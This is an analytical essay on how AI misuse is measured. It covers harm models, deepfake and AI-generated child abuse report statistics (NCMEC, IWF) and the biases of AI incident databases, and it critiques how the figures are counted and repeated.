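# Measuring AI misuse: counts of incidents and material against harm done

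## What can be measured between an AI capability and the harm it does?

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define AI misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that "harmful" is value-laden, and keep to cases that large parts of society would call harmful. Examples of AI misuse include criminals cloning a person's voice to call that person's parents, students making sexual images of classmates, and fraudsters having a chatbot write their emails.

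Governments, AI companies and researchers want to know how much AI misuse there is and whether it is getting worse. Nobody can measure this directly, so people count fake videos and malicious programs, collect press reports of incidents, or add up stolen money. They also run experiments to test whether an AI system makes someone better at a dangerous task. All of these numbers are called measures of "AI misuse", but it is hard to relate a count of fake videos to an amount of stolen money without knowing the steps that lead from one to the other.

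### From capability to harm

Phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, illustrates the steps from capability to harm. A language model's ability to write a convincing email in a colleague's name is a capability. When a criminal sets out to use it against a company, that is an attempt, and the emails the attempt produces are material. Spam filters stop some of the emails, and the rest reach people. If a recipient types a password into a fake login page, the attempt has succeeded. Realized harm is injury, loss or violation that people or institutions have suffered, and it occurs when the criminal then empties an account or sells the company's files.

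*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain a little differently, into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. This version usefully separates initial harm from impact. In the paper's phishing example, the initial harm is the break-in. The impact may be that a foreign state buys files stolen from an arms manufacturer and uses them to copy a weapon, leading to more deaths. A count of break-ins would not measure that impact.

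Anderljung and Hazell stress that misuse usually requires things no AI model provides. Someone with a computer-designed toxin still has to obtain the ingredients, make the toxin and distribute it. Someone with plenty of machine-written propaganda still needs social media accounts that look authentic. A capability can therefore advance a long way with no change in harm. For this reason, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) separate three questions in *The PPOu Framework*: whether a system can do a malicious task at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice.

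Each of the four families of measure sits at its own place on this chain.

An *artifact count* is a count of things made or found, such as deepfake videos (synthetic footage of real people), spam messages, malware samples or software flaws. It mostly measures material, though a software flaw comes earlier, since it is only an opening for an attempt that may never happen. Meta's *Content actioned*, the page where Facebook's owner explains its count of posts removed or otherwise acted on, gives the example of spammers who post the same malicious link 10 million times. When Meta removes every copy, the count rises by 10 million, whether people saw the spam a few times or a few thousand times.

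An *incident database* is a public collection of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These events are near the end of the chain from capability to harm, but the database includes only those that someone, usually a journalist, noticed and wrote about.

A *loss estimate* is a figure for money lost to misuse, based on complaints, surveys, press reports or projections. It is the only one of the four that is meant to measure total harm directly, which it does by leaving out harm without a price, such as fear or humiliation.

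An *uplift study* measures how much better people do at a harmful or dual-use task (one with both harmful and legitimate purposes) with AI than with other resources alone. This measurement comes early in the path from capability to harm, between what the AI can do and whether an attempt succeeds. A good study can show that AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but not how many people will try.

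Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their models, measure an earlier stage than any of these. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) treats benchmark scores as one input to an estimate of how often attacks will happen, along with factors such as cost and ease of use. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize the leading AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself. There is a practical reason for this. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) observes that a developer can assess the likelihood of harm with its own evaluation tools and internal data, whereas severity requires data about effects outside the company, so measures further from the harm tend to be cleaner.

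### Attempts, success and loss

Three quantities fix the total harm in any period:

H = N × p × L

Here N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the mean loss per success. This approach is old in risk management. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry consortium's standard, has the same three parts, called threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI apply the approach to AI misuse and split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI may both draw new people into crime and help existing criminals work faster. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the model to cyberattacks and gives the result as expected damage per year.

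The equation is true by definition, because the number of attempts (N) times successes per attempt times loss per success equals total loss (H). It is useful when someone claims to know H from N alone, because it shows that H also depends on the other two factors.

A hypothetical gang emails fake invoices to companies. In its first year it sends 100,000 emails, one in 1,000 invoices is paid, and the average payment is $5,000. In the second year it buys access to a language model and sends a million emails, but most of the additional ones go to firms with no reason to pay, filters begin to catch the style, and banks recover some of the money. In the third year it sends only 50,000 emails, using the model to research a few targets properly, and each email is written for one finance department.

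| Year | Attempts (N) | Chance of success (p) | Successes | Mean loss (L) | Total harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 1 in 500 | 100 | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |

Attempts rise tenfold in the second year, but harm falls by 60 per cent. In the third year, attempts fall to a twentieth of their second-year level, but harm rises 25-fold. Someone tracking only the emails would have wrongly concluded that the problem got worse in the second year and better in the third.

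The average harm per attempt, p × L, went from $5 to 20 cents to $100. A count of attempts tracks harm only while that product stays roughly constant, and there is no general reason to expect it to when the technology behind the attempts is changing. The Open Group's standard assumes that its risk factors are independent, which looks doubtful for AI misuse. If an attempt costs almost nothing, people will make attempts that weren't worth making before, so N rises and average p falls for the same reason. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) acknowledges that the volume of attacks may come to depend more on AI capability than on the number of attackers. It also uses the success rate of the extra, AI-enabled attempts, which may be very different from the average across all attackers.

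The count of attempts and p also need to use the same unit, which can be one email, one targeted company or one whole campaign. Multiplying a count of emails by the success rate of campaigns gives a meaningless result.

### Stocks, rates and early signs

Epidemiology already has terms for some of these measurements. The CDC, the US public health agency, defines incidence in its epidemiology course as new cases over a period, and prevalence as all cases, old and new, present at a given time. Prevalence can therefore rise because more people catch a disease or because people live with it for longer.

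Suppose that people upload 1,000 fake videos to a website every year and nobody takes any down. After five years the site holds 5,000. A researcher who counts the videos each January will see the total rise steadily, even though the rate of uploads has not changed. If the site then hires moderators who delete fake videos quickly, the January count will drop even if uploads double.

(The word "prevalence" has other uses, which does not help. Facebook (2019) defines it as the share of all content views that land on rule-breaking content, much as a regulator measures the concentration of a pollutant in air, so that a post with a million views weighs a million times as much as a post with one. That is a measure of people reached. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, use the word for the number of times a given harm turns up among 499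 published incidents.)

Dividing a count by a denominator, the total number of uses, attempts or people exposed, gives a rate. In the CDC's example, 30 of the 99 people who ate potato salad at a company picnic fell ill, a risk of about 30 per cent. The 30 cases alone would not show how high the risk was. Figures for AI misuse rarely include a denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that no public data on use exists for most kinds of AI harm, and that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given use does harm. A doubling of the count could therefore come from a doubling of any of the three.

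They propose estimating harm and exposure separately and comparing the trends. Where exposure rises and harm per exposure falls, they call the trend "mitigating" and take it as a sign that safeguards are working. That may be right, but total harm can still rise during a "mitigating" trend. If exposure triples while harm per exposure halves, total harm goes up by half. Harm per exposure is the right measure for judging safeguards, but deciding how many victims need help requires the total.

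Measures also differ in timing. OSHA's *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, separates lagging indicators, which record past injuries, from leading indicators, which measure what comes before an injury and so leave time to act. Its example is a car assembly line where trips and falls hurt 22 workers in a year. Falls are the lagging indicator, and the frequency of floor clean-ups is the leading one. In one scenario, the clean-up record is perfect because staff clean the floor every day, but people keep falling because the cleaning happens in the afternoon and the floor is cluttered again by morning.

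Misuse counts can fail in the same way. A count of deepfakes or malware samples is a leading indicator only if changes in the count come before changes in the harm. Someone has to check this, because it doesn't follow from the material coming before the harm on the chain.

### Harm that involves AI and harm that AI caused

Suppose a man uses a clone of a young man's voice to phone his grandmother, a retired teacher. He says her grandson is in jail and asks for $4,000 in bail, and she pays. Suppose she would have paid even without the clone, because she was frightened, the line was bad, and the caller had run the same scam in his own voice for years.

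Suppose a woman loses $4,000 to a fraud that involved AI, and she would have lost the same amount without AI. An incident database could list the case, and a loss estimate for AI-enabled fraud could include the money. But the AI-attributable harm is zero, because it includes only the part of realized harm that would not have happened without AI.

Nobody can observe the call that the man would have made without the clone, so a single case seldom shows whether the clone made the difference. Comparing many cases can show how many successful calls are due to AI. If 5 calls in 100 succeed with an ordinary voice and 8 in 100 succeed with a cloned one, then all 8 involve AI but only 3 are due to it, and no investigator could say which 3. Murray and colleagues make this comparison by first estimating a baseline, the risk with little or no use of AI, and treating only the addition as marginal risk.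 The attributable harm is N₁p₁L₁ − N₀p₀L₀, where the subscript 0 marks the values without AI.

AI can affect harm through any of the factors. Even if a cloned voice doesn't make scam calls more persuasive, it still does attributable harm if the software behind it lets a scammer make a thousand calls a day instead of thirty. The baseline is also an estimate, and it gets less accurate over time because once every scammer uses a cloned voice, there are no ordinary scam calls left to compare with.

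Incident reports cannot show how much of the harm AI caused. Li and colleagues say they generally could not infer causes from the reports they studied, and they coded the worst case when a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed.

### Checking a measure against what happened later

The easy measures would be good enough if they rose and fell with the harm, and sometimes they might. We can test this by comparing what a measure showed at the time, before anyone knew the outcome, with the harm that followed. The measure might have predicted the size of the harm, so that a large rise in the measure came before a large rise in losses or injuries. It might also have predicted the kind of harm and victim, or the timing. A measure can predict one of these and miss another. For example, a count of phishing emails might climb a year before a crime wave, and so predict its timing, without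 indicating that the criminals would lock hospital computers for ransom instead of emptying bank accounts.

The Open Group's standard uses a similar test, counting a risk estimate as accurate if the later loss falls within its range. Its example is a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an earthquake damaging a data centre, at a cost of between $1,000 and $5 million. This test is easy to pass, because the losses from most earthquakes would fall within so wide a range, and one quiet year cannot refute a 10 per cent chance. Murray and colleagues want claims that can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly harm figures do not change, the modellers know they have to re-examine the model. They also admit that data on realized harm from AI is scarce, so few such checks are possible for now, although spam and malware have much longer records.

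A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a rising count of phishing emails leads companies to buy better filters, and the filters prevent the harm, the count looks like a false alarm. A fair check has to account for what people did after the warning.

For some material, though, there are hardly any steps between the material and the harm. A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, can wrong that person as soon as someone makes it or shares it. Bernardi and colleagues list the production of such images among the tangible harms that openly released AI models have already caused, and their definition of initial harm includes violations of a person's rights. Because p is so close to 1, counting the material comes close to counting the harm. The count is still rough, because a thousand images may show a thousand women or only one, and one image may stay unseen on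 a laptop while another spreads through a whole school.

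## What do counts of deepfakes and AI-made abuse images tell us?

Counts of deepfakes and AI-made abuse images go up when people make more of them, but also when someone searches harder or more people have a reason to report what they find. The people who compile these counts search the web, run detection software, check reports to a hotline, or extrapolate from an older figure. Each of these methods can produce a rise even when harm has not increased.

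One way to count deepfakes is to search websites for them. In *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019), Deeptrace, a company that built deepfake detectors, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the figure of seven months earlier. Researchers who make such counts search deepfake forums, dedicated deepfake websites and some of the world's most popular pornography sites, according to *Online safety in NI* by the Northern Irish fact-checking service FactCheckNI. The count rises when they add a site to the list, and it leaves out whatever isn't on a public website, such as a cloned voice on a phone call or a fake nude in a school group chat. The choice of sites also helps to explain the much-repeated finding that 96 per cent of deepfakes are pornographic, because videos found on pornography sites are mostly pornographic.

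Counts of deepfake videos online can differ widely. Letzing (2021), in *How to tell reality from a deepfake*, a World Economic Forum article, cites one startup's estimate of 145,277 by June 2020. Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) had found 49,081 at about the same time, according to Discover Magazine's *Deepfakes*.

Detection software allows a more careful count. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) used a detector on 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and found that 5.86 per cent of the election-related images were deepfakes. This is a share of a known total, so it doesn't rise just because people post more pictures, but it does depend on the detector's mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of real images, then about 19 of the 59 images it flagged in every thousand would be real, and the true share would be nearer 4 per cent. A more sensitive detector also gives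 a higher count from the same images.

Hotlines take reports from companies and the public, and trained staff check some of the material. The number of reports rises when a hotline becomes better known or when a law requires companies to report. The number of images checked is limited by how fast the staff can work.

Extrapolation requires no new material, only an old figure multiplied by an assumed growth rate. The best-known number about deepfakes appears to have been calculated this way.

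### Eight million deepfakes

Deepfakes increased from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025, according to an estimate that Lyu (2025) attributes to the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike. Lyu, a computer scientist who researches deepfakes, reports the estimate in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, an essay that Fortune republished from The Conversation.

The 8 million figure came from the UK government, not DeepStrike, according to Khalil (2025) in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, DeepStrike's own page of figures. In a November 2026 revision, Khalil explains that earlier versions of the page reported the figure and that some articles then credited it to DeepStrike.

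The UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a case study about its work on detection technology, describes the government's figure of 8 million as "projected" for 2025 and gives neither a source nor a method. The trade site Biometric Update quoted the projection in *UK government declares deepfakes greatest challenge of the online age* in February 2025, with ten months of the year remaining.

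The older figure of 500,000 comes from DeepMedia, a company working on detection tools. It estimated that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes "will be shared" on social media in 2023, according to the Reuters story *Deepfaking it* (2023). The baseline was therefore also a forecast, and it covered only video and voice deepfakes on social media. Context, a news site, later cited DeepMedia in a story about elections in Asia, but changed "about" to "at least" and "will be shared" to "were shared". DeepMedia's founder, Rijul Gupta, told the US Senate in April 2024 of an "exponential increase" in deepfakes on social media, but gave no count or method (*Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, 2024).

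It is less clear who turned 500,000 into 8 million. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics*, a security vendor's list, credits both numbers to "DeepMedia via Reuters", but the DeepMedia estimate in the Reuters story is for 2023 alone. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a weak paper by another vendor, describes the 8 million as "consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months", and half a million doubled four times in two years is exactly 8 million. In 2020, Sensity had reported a doubling time of about six months for videos it found by searching. Most likely, somebody extended DeepMedia's 2023 forecast using Sensity's older growth rate, which was measured on different material, but this is a guess because the UK government has not explained how it calculated the figure.

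The figure was later stated with more certainty. In July 2025 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) still called it a projection. In February 2026 the UK government wrote in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that 8 million deepfakes "are estimated to have been shared" in 2025. Another UK government case study has no hedge: "around eight million deepfakes were shared". A new measurement would be unlikely to match the previous year's projection exactly, so this is almost certainly the old projection put in the past tense.

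Lyu's essay also gives "annual growth nearing 900%", which can't be right for these numbers. Sixteenfold growth over two years is fourfold a year, or 300 per cent. The 900 per cent probably comes from two figures in Letzing's article, 14,678 in 2019 and 145,277 in June 2020, an increase of 890 per cent. The first is Deeptrace's count, but the second is three times what the same company found in mid-2020, so the rate seems to come partly from comparing one company's search with another's.

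None of these publications describes a count of the deepfakes people shared in 2025, or a way to repeat the estimate. The true number may well be higher than 8 million. Khalil cites a dataset built from news reports that linked 3.46 million synthetic files to 821 attacks in the first half of 2026, with a single tool producing much of the output. The number of files for those six months therefore depends largely on how much people used that tool, which barely affects the number of attacks. Even a correct total for 2025 would combine fraud, sexual abuse, satire and entertainment, so it could double without any change in the number of people hurt.

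### The 1.5 million CyberTipline reports

Counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material have a firmer basis, because hotlines hold actual reports. NCMEC, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, is a US non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, where US companies must by law report suspected abuse material they find on their services. NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a 14-fold rise followed by a 22-fold one.

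The first two figures count reports, not cases. One report may concern many files or none, and about 77 per cent of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 involved users outside the United States. *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026), a Global Issues news article, nevertheless describes both figures as "cases in the United States" of technology-facilitated child abuse.

In *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC broke the 2025 total down by what the reports were about:

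| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 (more than) |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, from other reporters | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading an image with a text prompt to try to generate such material | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to an existing abuse file without a prompt | 145,000 |
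| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | 133,000 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **1,430,000** |
| **NCMEC's total** | **1,500,000** |

The rows add up to about 70,000 less than the total of 1.5 million. NCMEC doesn't explain the shortfall, but it may be because every figure is a rounded minimum. The total includes 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-made abuse material, which is what most readers would assume the whole total counts. Those reports are less than half of one per cent of the total and equal to a tenth of the shortfall.

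Amazon's 1.1 million reports came from data that the company was collecting to train AI models. Its software compared a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, with the hashes of known abuse images of real children. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes an Amazon spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also set the threshold for a match so loosely that it expected "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files may not have shown abuse. NCMEC could not act on the reports because they included neither the files nor their hashes. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information for actionable reports because the data came from third parties.

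The CyberTipline form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies tick it for such different reasons that a tick reveals little. Pfefferkorn explains this in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, based on interviews that she and colleagues at Stanford conducted with staff at NCMEC and at technology companies. One company may tick the box because a user made a new image, and another because a user typed a request for one or uploaded a known abuse photograph to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it when it found a match in its training data, so scans for old photographs ended up in a count of AI misuse. The form's technical documentation gives the box only one meaning, that the file itself is AI-made.

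The press took a ticked box to mean that a report involved AI-generated material. In July 2025 the New York Times warned in a headline that AI-made abuse images were "flooding the internet". Its story put the number of AI-related reports to NCMEC at 485,000 in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. A day later the newspaper added a correction saying that the figure included attempts to create material as well as finished material. That was still wrong, because Amazon's reports, 78 per cent of the total, involved neither. NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" on its blog and did not break the number down. The press release for a Senate bill cited the newspaper. Six months later, in January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation found out what Amazon had been reporting.

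Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC that day and asked for a form with finer categories. NCMEC answered that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its systems to allow them, but that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to put in a report. Both are right, because finer categories would have let Amazon say what it had found, and Amazon could also have said so in the free-text field the form already had.

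The correction to the scare went a little too far. Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-made abuse material were "very low-volume", and the head of the CyberTipline had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Subtracting Amazon's reports from the breakdown NCMEC published two months later leaves between 330,000 and 400,000 for 2025. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, some or all of which may be in that year's total of 67,000, so the comparable figure for 2024 is between about 36,000 and 67,000. Reports from everyone else grew at least fivefold, and perhaps elevenfold.

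How much of that growth is new abuse material depends largely on the 145,000 reports of people applying AI tools to an existing file without a prompt. In one place, NCMEC says these users "alter or manipulate" the files, which would mean they made new abuse images out of old ones. In another, it says they "engage or alter" a file, which might include someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot and gets a refusal. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* adds these reports to the 7,000 and the 30,000, for a total of 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material. A journalist could therefore cite NCMEC for a 2025 figure of 7,000, 182,000 or 1.5 million.

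Such a total depends largely on how a handful of companies report. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI filed another 75,000 of the AI-related reports, and everyone other than OpenAI and Amazon filed about 30,000. NCMEC notes that Amazon's reporting improved in early 2026. If Amazon also tightened its matching threshold, the AI-related total for 2026 could drop by hundreds of thousands without any child being safer.

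### When the law changes the count

Legislators can change a count as easily as a company can. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required online platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, just as they already reported abuse material. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023, the year before the law, and more than twelve times as many (105,877) in 2025, its first full year.

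NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the law and doesn't claim that twelve times as many children were trafficked. It describes the new number as "a more realistic reflection" of how many children traffickers sell online, which implies that the low 2023 figure was misleading. A reporting duty can make a count more accurate and still make it unusable as a trend, because the counts before and after the law measure different things. The 2025 figure is the better guide to how many investigators to hire, but showing whether trafficking is growing will take a few more years of counts under the same rule.

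The act also covers online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child on the internet for sexual purposes. Reports of enticement rose by more than 150 per cent in 2025, to 1.4 million. NCMEC names the law as one of several influences, and it is not possible to tell from the total how much of the increase is new crime. Reports of violent groups that push children to hurt themselves and others, a smaller category, more than doubled, which NCMEC attributes largely to better reporting by companies.

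Something similar happened with AI-related reports, without any new law. NCMEC began tracking them in 2023, added an option to mark individual files as AI-made that October, and opened a separate channel with Amazon in 2024. Part of the rise from 4,700 to 67,000 must come from companies learning that the category existed, but the totals don't show how much.

### Images that analysts have checked

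Counts are much more accurate when a trained person looks at each item. NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Over the same period, the companies that sent the material marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, so they failed to mark at least nine in ten of the AI-made files they sent. They also ticked the AI box on more than a million reports that contained no AI-made images.

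Even when images are carefully labelled, counts can include repeats, because people circulate the same picture many times. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images of all kinds in 2025, and fewer than half were unique. Of the videos, 28 per cent were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in NCMEC's submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. A total that includes repeats gives some indication of how widely people share the material, which matters to the child in it, but it doesn't measure the number of children or the number of new images.

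The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove abuse material from the internet, counts material that its own researchers have assessed. In 2025 it identified more than 8,000 AI-made images and videos from user reports, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026). NCMEC's AI-related reports rose 22-fold over the same period. The two organisations receive different material from different people, but most of such a wide gap must come from differences in what they count.

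The 14 per cent rise obscures a change in the kind of material. The IWF counted 2 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times story of July 2025 also cited these British figures, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Techdirt's article. A combined total counts a video the same as a still image, so it could rise only slightly while the number of videos grew by more than a thousand.

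Changes in effort or rules are unlikely to explain that rise. A new legal duty increased trafficking reports twelvefold, but this hand-checked count rose more than 600-fold. For effort or rules to account for that, the analysts would have had to miss hundreds of videos in the first half of 2024, when they were already finding thousands of AI-made still images. Much more plausibly, people had begun to make the videos because the software had become good enough.

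The complaint that artifact counts don't measure harm arguably applies less to this material, because a sexual image of a real child wrongs that child even if nothing more is done with it. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, says, "The harm from deepfake abuse is real and urgent." A verified count therefore comes close to a count of violations, provided the items are distinct and show real children. On this view, the mistake in 2025 was to count reports instead of images that someone had looked at.

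However, verification will become less reliable as synthetic images improve. Desmarais reports that the IWF's investigators find it increasingly difficult to tell them from photographs. When an analyst mistakes an AI-made image for a photograph, it still counts towards the total for abuse material but not towards the AI total. The AI total could therefore level off, or even fall, because the fakes had become more realistic. Analysts could also mistake a photograph for an AI-made image, which is more dangerous because police who believe a picture is synthetic may not look for the child.

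A verified count of files also does not show how many children are involved. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse material, compared with 158,000 labelled files. Dividing one number by the other would be meaningless, because most victims remain unidentified, some files may show no real child, and offenders made some of the others from old photographs of children whose abuse police have known about for years. UNICEF estimates from a survey in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Many of those images were presumably on classmates' phones, where neither a hotline nor a scanner would find them.

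Counts of files also don't measure severity. According to NCMEC, when a child refuses to send a nude picture, some offenders generate one and use it as blackmail. Other offenders are people in the child's life with direct access to the child. A blackmail case may add only one image to the count, while a man who generates pictures of no one in particular can add ten thousand.

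## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

An incident database counts events instead of files, so a blackmailer who makes one image and a man who makes ten thousand can each appear as a single entry. Its total depends on which events get into the news and on how editors or software decide which articles describe the same event.

### Four databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project started in November 2020, indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident and whether it belongs under an existing one. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, mostly after coming across an article.

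*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a series of posts on the AIID's website, lists 108 new incidents in the three months to January 2026. The post for May to July lists 148 and ends at incident number 1,618. Judging by the incident numbers, another 109 were added from February to April, so the AIID is growing by nearly 500 incidents a year. Many of the events happened well before they were added. Incident 1057, in which antisemitic groups manipulated Google's image search, dates from 2017, three years before the database opened.

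People also choose the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the records of several databases and found 2,872 separate incidents since 2016 in the AIID and AIAAIC combined. The AIID had roughly 1,650 incidents at the time, so at least about 1,200 must have come from AIAAIC alone.

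The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor that relies on software. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a language model labels each group an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The monitor listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards at the end of September 2026 and about 18,935 six weeks later. It gained more than twice as many entries in those six weeks as the AIID did in nine months.

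Some of those entries describe no event. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), listed among incidents and hazards, is an entry for an article about deepfakes growing by "nearly 900%". Lyu's essay gave the same growth rate, which doesn't fit the essay's own numbers. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Political, Financial, and Reputational Harm Globally* (2025) groups a real $25 million fraud with a ZDNet guide for businesses, though the software's own note describes the guide as an overview with no particular event.

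The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the incidents in the AIID by type of risk and by severity, and adds none of its own. Its June 2026 export has 1,498 incidents, of which 567 fall under "malicious actors", the largest category, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. Because the tracker takes its incidents from the AIID, a rise in its count doesn't independently confirm a rise in the AIID's.

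A database's count can depend more on how it merges reports than on how many harms occurred. The OECD's software looks at articles in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can create a second entry for the same death. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

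The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries about general findings. One of the two was OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The same problem therefore appears to have grown threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or more than five-thousandfold in a year, depending on the database and the unit.

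### How a fraud becomes an entry

Suppose a criminal clones the voice of the owner of a small furniture company in Portugal, phones his bookkeeper and persuades her to transfer €40,000. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event like this must pass to enter a database.

*Detection* is easy here, because the owner will notice the missing money. *Attribution* is harder, because nobody recorded the call and the bookkeeper, who heard her boss's voice, may conclude that the caller was a good mimic. *Recording* happens when she tells the bank and the police, but their forms may have a box for payment fraud and none for AI. *Disclosure* would embarrass the company, so the owner asks her to keep quiet. A local newspaper may still hear of the fraud and print four paragraphs in Portuguese. *Capture* then depends on an AIID volunteer finding the article or the OECD's news feed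 including that newspaper. The event must also fit the database's definition of an incident, which a fraud easily does.

Suppose 1,000 such frauds happen in a year. Companies discover 900 of them, suspect AI in 300 and mention it in their records of 200. Journalists hear about 20 of those 200, and a database adds 10. If a television series about voice cloning makes victims twice as likely to suspect AI the next year, the database will add 20, even if the number of frauds stays the same.

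Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with another. The reasoning is valid, but biases in reports of AI misuse are unlikely to stay constant while public awareness of AI is changing so quickly.

AI incident databases are most likely to record events that are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously connected to AI, and that happen to English speakers with the means to complain. Examples include a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media and a fatal crash of a self-driving car. Algorithmic bias cases that end up in court have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do some terrorism cases, which governments may keep quiet for national security reasons. Databases seldom record slow and diffuse harms. For example, a credit-scoring model might penalise certain postcodes for years in a country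 where no journalist investigates, and the lender might eventually replace the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Misuse is especially hard to record because the people responsible try to hide it, and failed attempts usually go unreported. The AIID has 21 entries for 2025 that match deepfake investment scams against US residents, while the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Not all of those complaints involved deepfakes, but most victims of fraud never complain to anyone, so the AIID has probably recorded well under one per cent of the cases.

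Companies rarely publish the information that the databases lack. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the company that supplied or used the AI had reported only 33 of them. EU law requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

### Counts of deepfake incidents

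Incident counts differ widely between databases, even on a single topic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,143 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, after removing duplicates. Most of that difference must come from how each database finds incidents, since the OECD's software scans far more news than a few volunteers can read.

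Figures from a single tracker can also be inconsistent. Resemble AI, a company that sells software for generating and detecting synthetic media, published four reports on 2025 deepfake incidents: the *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report*, the *Q2 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025), the *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) and *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026).

| Report | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
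| First quarter | January to April 2025 | 163 |
| Second quarter, looking back | First quarter of 2025 | 345 |
| Second quarter | April to June 2025 | 487 |
| Third quarter | July to September 2025 | 2,031 |
| Annual | All of 2025 | 1,567 |

The third quarter can't have had more incidents than the whole year. The most likely explanation is that the company changed what it counted. SecurityBrief US reports that Resemble AI drew the 1,567 incidents from 3,253 news stories. The last three quarterly figures in the table before the annual total add up to 2,863, which is plausible for nine months of news stories but not of incidents. However, the third-quarter report calls its 2,031 incidents "unique" and "verified". Its breakdown by gender lists 45 incidents with female targets as 34.6 per cent, which implies that it covers only about 130 incidents.

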